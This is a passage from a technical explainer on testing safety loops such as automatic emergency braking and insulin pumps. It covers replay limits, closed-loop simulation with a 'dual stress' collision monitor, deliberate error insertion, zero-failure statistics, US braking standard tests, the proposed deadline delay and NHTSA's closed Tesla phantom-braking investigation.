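| Replay of recorded data | How often each error occurs on real sensor data | What happens once the loop acts differently from the recorded system |
| Simulation with the loop closed | How errors and actions affect each other over an episode | Effects of anything the simulator leaves out, such as glare or a frightened driver |
| Deliberate errors | How much harm each error does, and whether the detector and fallback limit it | How often the error occurs |
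| Trials with users | Whether people notice, tolerate and adapt to the interventions | Rare errors, and errors too dangerous to cause on purpose |
| Monitoring in use | Hazards that nobody thought to test | Errors that nobody reports or records |

### When a recording stops being valid

In a replay, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the new software and compare its output with the true state. Replay is cheap and the data contain real noise, but the recording stops being valid once the new software would have acted differently from the recorded system.

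Suppose a recording shows a car travelling at 50 km/h, 40 metres from an obstacle, and the driver waits one second before braking. The new software would have braked immediately, at 5 metres per second squared. By the end of that second, the car would have been doing 32 km/h with 28.6 metres left. In the recording it is still doing 50 km/h with 26.1 metres left, so the software has to respond to a situation it would have prevented.

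Replaying recorded data can make the software look worse or better than it is. A new pump controller might have prevented a patient's overnight glucose low of 50 mg/dL by suspending insulin an hour earlier, but the low still appears in the replay. If the new controller would instead have given too much insulin, the replay shows the wrong dose but not the dangerous fall in glucose that would have followed.

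Recordings also lack the situations that only the new software's mistakes would create. A good driver rarely drifts to the edge of the lane, so the recordings contain few images from that position, and a replay can't show whether the software would recover.

Engineers can still use a replay to fill in the confusion matrix and measure how long errors last. They should measure the effects of actions only up to the first point where the new software's action differs from the recorded one. Running the new software silently in devices already in use provides far more data, but it has the same limit, because the old software still controls the actuator.

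### Close the loop in simulation

In a closed-loop simulation, each action the software takes changes the simulated world, and its next readings come from that changed world. Engineers can also repeat an episode and change only one thing, which is impossible on a road or in a patient.

*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) used such a repeat to test a collision monitor for a small self-driving car. The car's controller plans about a second ahead and tries to keep a minimum distance from every other vehicle. With each plan, it also calculates a number called a multiplier for each distance limit. The multiplier measures how much easier the plan would become if that limit were slightly looser. The monitor adds up the multipliers and raises an alarm when the total, the "dual stress", is too high.

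A high total means the car is running out of ways to escape, which depends on more than how close the other vehicles are. In six pairs of runs, another car cut in on exactly the same path in both runs of each pair. The total stayed at zero when the neighbouring lane was open, and the alarm fired when a third car blocked that lane.

The researchers compared this monitor with a set of 15 detectors based on distance, time to collision and required braking. They allowed both the monitor and the set a false alarm rate of up to 10% in safe scenarios. In 2,000 simulated scenarios with six cars crossing the road, the car had 309 collisions that braking could have prevented. A warning counted as timely if it came at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking would work.

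| Timely warning from | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Both monitors | 128 |
| Dual stress only | 85 |
| Distance detectors only | 18 |
| Neither | 78 |

For 231 collisions (75%), at least one monitor gave a timely warning. Monitors also raised an alarm for the other 78, but typically about 0.05 seconds after the deadline. Counting alarms without checking their timing would have given a detection rate of 100%.

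Chahine and colleagues then repeated the 85 scenarios in which only the dual-stress alarm was timely, with the car braking fully as soon as the alarm fired. The car avoided the collision in 82 of them, or 96.5%. They had not yet run a matched control, in which the car brakes just as hard at times when no alarm has fired. Without that control, the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the alarm's timing, because braking at arbitrary moments might also have prevented most of the collisions.

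The high success rate is also less surprising because the researchers chose these 85 cases for having alarms that came early enough for braking to work, according to a simple calculation. The repeat confirmed that calculation in a more realistic simulation that included tyre slip and steering lag. It did not test full braking in the safe scenarios where the monitor raises false alarms, so the 82 avoided collisions cannot be weighed against any harm from unnecessary braking.

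The simulation closed the loop only for the car itself. The other vehicles kept their course and speed whatever it did, so the simulation couldn't test whether a driver behind would brake in response. The simulated car was one-tenth of normal size and had no camera that could introduce perception errors. Testing whether the monitor makes a real car safer would require traffic that reacts, a model of perception errors, and braking runs in both dangerous and safe scenarios.

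### Insert each type of error on purpose

Waiting for a simulated classifier to make a rare mistake wastes most of the runs. Engineers can insert the mistake instead:

1. Run an episode in which the loop works correctly.
2. Repeat it from the same starting point, but replace the predicted class with a wrong one at a chosen moment.
3. Vary the wrong class, how long it lasts and the stage of the episode.
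4. Compare each outcome with the outcome of the original run.

The comparison requires a simulator that gives the same result each time it runs the same episode, as the one in the dual-stress study did. Otherwise, random variation could cause the difference. Testing each of the headset's 12 possible errors at four durations and five stages would take 240 runs per episode. Researchers have used the same approach on people by making powered legs switch to the wrong settings.

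Engineers simulate a suppressed intervention by replacing the correct class with one that triggers no action. They simulate a wrong or unneeded intervention by inserting a class that triggers another action, and a late intervention by delaying the data or the command while leaving every label correct.

A short delay can do more damage than a large change in the machine. In the dual-stress study, delaying the measurements by 0.1 seconds raised the number of preventable collisions from 309 to 969, while reducing the tyres' grip by a quarter raised it to 402.

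Engineers should also insert faults in the detector and the fallback, including faults that also affect the classifier. For example, if a pump's controller and monitor use the same glucose sensor in the real device, the test should send a frozen glucose reading to both.

The response to an alarm also needs testing. Chahine and colleagues tried two responses in a simulated merge, and the detector was equally accurate with both. When the alarm made the car yield, it did so safely, although this didn't increase its distance from the other vehicle. When the alarm made it accelerate, it drove off the road.

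Inserted errors show how harmful an error is, and replay shows how common it is. The designer can multiply the two:

harm per 1,000 episodes = errors per 1,000 episodes × P(harm | error)

Suppose the loop suppresses needed braking in 2 of every 1,000 approaches, and 30% of the suppressions inserted in testing cause a crash. That gives 0.6 expected crashes per 1,000 approaches. Suppose the loop also brakes unnecessarily in 50 of every 1,000 approaches, but only 0.1% of the unneeded braking events inserted in testing cause a crash. That gives 0.05 expected crashes. Suppressed braking therefore leads to 12 times as many expected crashes as unneeded braking, although it is 25 times rarer.

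Multiplying the error rate by the average harm per error gives the wrong total if real errors cluster in conditions where they do more harm. Darkness, for example, makes it harder for the software to detect a pedestrian and for the driver to step in. Inserting the error at random times of day would therefore underestimate the harm, so engineers should do the multiplication separately for each condition.

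### Trials with users

A simulator contains its designer's assumptions about people, so it won't include a person who puts a foot down while the powered knee is lifting it unless somebody thought of that case first.

A trial needs at least three conditions to measure the effects of errors: no system (which the headset study left out), the loop working normally, and the loop with inserted errors. Suppressed and wrong interventions need separate conditions so that researchers can tell their effects apart.

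Some errors are too dangerous to cause deliberately in trials with people. Researchers can't ethically make a defibrillator ignore fibrillation, for example. In other trials, they can reduce the risk by using a harness, limiting the actuator's force or giving an observer a stop button. But these precautions also change behaviour, since someone in a harness may take a fall less seriously.

Short trials also can't measure complacency or distrust that builds up over months. A driver who watches the road carefully during a two-hour test may stop doing so after six months without a problem.

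### How much a run without failures proves

If a loop passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

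A braking loop that handles 1,000 simulated approaches without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 0.3%. If a fleet of cars meets 100,000 similar approaches a year, that rate would mean 300 failures. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. One failure in *n* approaches raises the upper limit on the rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

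The trials have to be independent and typical of real use. If the team made its 1,000 approaches by slightly varying 20 recorded ones, the evidence could be as weak as that from 20 independent trials, which would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%. A software update also weakens the evidence from earlier trials, because the new version may fail on cases that the old one passed.

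The main reason to insert rare errors on purpose is that finding them through test driving alone would take too long. Cruise estimated that its collision software might repeat its dangerous mistake as rarely as once in 160 million kilometres. Confirming a rate that low would take 480 million kilometres of driving without such an event.

### Braking tests in US law

Automatic emergency braking is one of the few mitigation loops with legal tests for both missed and unneeded interventions. The US tests are in the federal regulation *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), which covers vehicles of up to 4,536 kilograms. In the first eight tests in the table, the car must warn the driver and then brake without touching the target. In the last two, it must not brake sharply.

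| Situation | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80, or 70–100 if the driver also brakes | Day |
| Car ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 | Day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at a run | 10–60 | Day |
| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 | Day |
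| Adult standing in the car's path | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | 10–65 | Day and dark |
| Steel plate lying flat on the road | 80 | Day |
| Gap of 4.5 metres between two parked cars | 80 | Day |

Where the standard gives a range, the tester can choose any speed within it, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the system to the test. In the runs that simulate a driver braking, a machine presses the pedal moderately about a second after the warning, and the system has to add whatever further braking is needed.

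The steel plate and parked car tests check whether the system brakes for metal objects that pose no danger. The car fails if automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that the driver's own braking would produce. Braking at 0.25 g slows a car by almost 9 km/h every second, so a car can pass even if it slows noticeably for no reason.

The two tests cover a tiny sample of the situations in which a car should not brake. Even if the car drove over the steel plate 100 times without braking sharply, this would only show that it brakes sharply for fewer than about 3% of such plates. It would provide no evidence about shadows or bridges.

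The test conditions also exclude rain, fog, driving towards a low sun, overhead signs and bridges, and dirt on the sensors. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, 2024) therefore describes the tests as ensuring that systems prevent crashes "in a controlled testing environment". The standard does address blocked sensors by requiring a warning light when the system detects that it can no longer meet the requirements. A confident wrong label wouldn't trigger the light, because the system wouldn't detect a fault.

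Manufacturers may not let drivers turn automatic braking off, except in a few cases such as towing. This removes most of the risk that annoyed drivers will give up their protection, but it also means they can't turn the system off if their car keeps braking for no reason.

### The proposed delay to 2031

Most manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate by September 2029. On 24 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains why. In preliminary tests of 2025 models, current systems had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light, and the agency's head said that the technology had "not progressed as much as expected". NHTSA also asked for data on false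 braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

Safety groups objected on the same day. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) spoke for an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations. She called the delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. She cited NHTSA's estimate that the rule would save hundreds of lives a year and opposed weakening its requirements.

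The 90% figure is weak evidence that manufacturers are ready, because "some form" of automatic braking can fall far short of the federal standard. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, reports that a system could meet an earlier voluntary pledge by slowing the car by 16 km/h in one of two tests, at 19 and 40 km/h. The federal standard requires the car to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle when travelling at 80 km/h. According to IIHS, many current systems do much better than the pledge required, but that doesn't establish how many would meet the federal standard.

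NHTSA's announcement doesn't give the failure rates from its tests either, so outsiders can't judge whether two more years are needed. The request for data on false braking is relevant even though the announcement describes braking that is too late or too weak, because a manufacturer could pass more of the tests done in the dark by making its system brake on weaker evidence. That would probably cause more false braking on real roads, and the two daylight tests might not catch it.

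### Why NHTSA closed its Tesla investigation

Most of what regulators know about unneeded braking comes from drivers' complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y after 354 complaints in nine months that the cars braked suddenly at highway speed with nothing ahead (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2022). By early May, the total had reached 758 (NHTSA, letter to Tesla, 2022).

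The agency announced on 2 July 2026 that it had closed the investigation, which by then covered 695,000 cars, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) gives the reasons. The agency had received 1,182 reports and Tesla 25,731, and none involved a crash or an injury. The cars typically lost 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds but stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually overrode the braking with the accelerator. The cars did not slow enough to cause a rear-end collision. Tesla had issued software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026.

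This braking came from Tesla's cruise control and driver-assistance functions, which NHTSA treats as separate from automatic emergency braking, so the investigation doesn't show how often the emergency system brakes unnecessarily. It does show that false braking on the road can differ considerably from the legal tests. Many drivers described sunny roads with shadows rather than metal objects, and the gentlest reported slowdowns, about 0.15 g, would have been within the standard's limit.

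The absence of crashes is fairly strong evidence that a single event was not very dangerous. NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports after removing duplicates, so the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of a crash below about 1 in 8,600 per event. But the rule works only if the sample is representative, and drivers chose which events to report. NHTSA noted that complaints to the agency rose around the time of a recall, the opening of the investigation and press coverage.

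Publicity also makes the later fall in complaints harder to interpret. Tesla's updates may have fixed most of the problem, but drivers may also have got used to it, stopped using cruise control or seen no point in complaining again. NHTSA states that closing the investigation is not a finding that no safety defect exists.

### Log the decisions not to act

The regulator received fewer than one report of sudden braking for every 20 that Tesla held, even though sudden braking is an obvious error. The gap is probably far wider for suppressed interventions. If a car fails to brake and the driver brakes in time, the driver may never realise that the system missed anything. If the driver doesn't brake either, the result looks like an ordinary crash.

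Complaints therefore push designers to make systems intervene less. Suppose an update halves the number of unneeded interventions but doubles the number of needed ones that the system suppresses. Complaints would fall, and the manufacturer could conclude that the update had made the cars safer. The only reliable protection against this mistake is a record of the interventions the system suppresses, which Standard 127 doesn't require.

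| What to log | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| The scores for every class | Hazards that almost triggered an intervention |
| The action that the loop withheld, and the reason | Whether the threshold, the waiting time, the detector or the fallback prevented it |
| The times of the reading, decision, command and actuator response | Late interventions |
| The physical situation, such as speed and distance, or glucose and active insulin | Whether an intervention was needed |
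| What the person did next | Signs of a real hazard, such as hard braking or eating sugar |
| The software version and settings | Whether an update changed the errors |

In Tempe, investigators could establish that the software had detected an emergency and then held back the brakes, because the car had recorded both events. At 100 bytes per decision and ten decisions a second, such a log takes up only 3.6 megabytes an hour, though storing camera images as well would take far more.

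Besides logging near misses, the device needs triggers that don't depend on the classifier, because a classifier may give a real hazard a score close to zero. A car can keep the last 30 seconds of data in memory and save them whenever the driver brakes hard or swerves, or an airbag goes off. An insulin pump can do the same when a fingertip test disagrees with the sensor. Reviewers then look for hazards that a person responded to and the loop did not.

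These triggers miss hazards that the person also overlooked and that did no harm. To find those, reviewers need a random sample of quiet periods, which has to be large because hazards are rare. If reviewers check 3,000 one-second windows and find no missed hazard, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or 3.6 windows per hour of driving.
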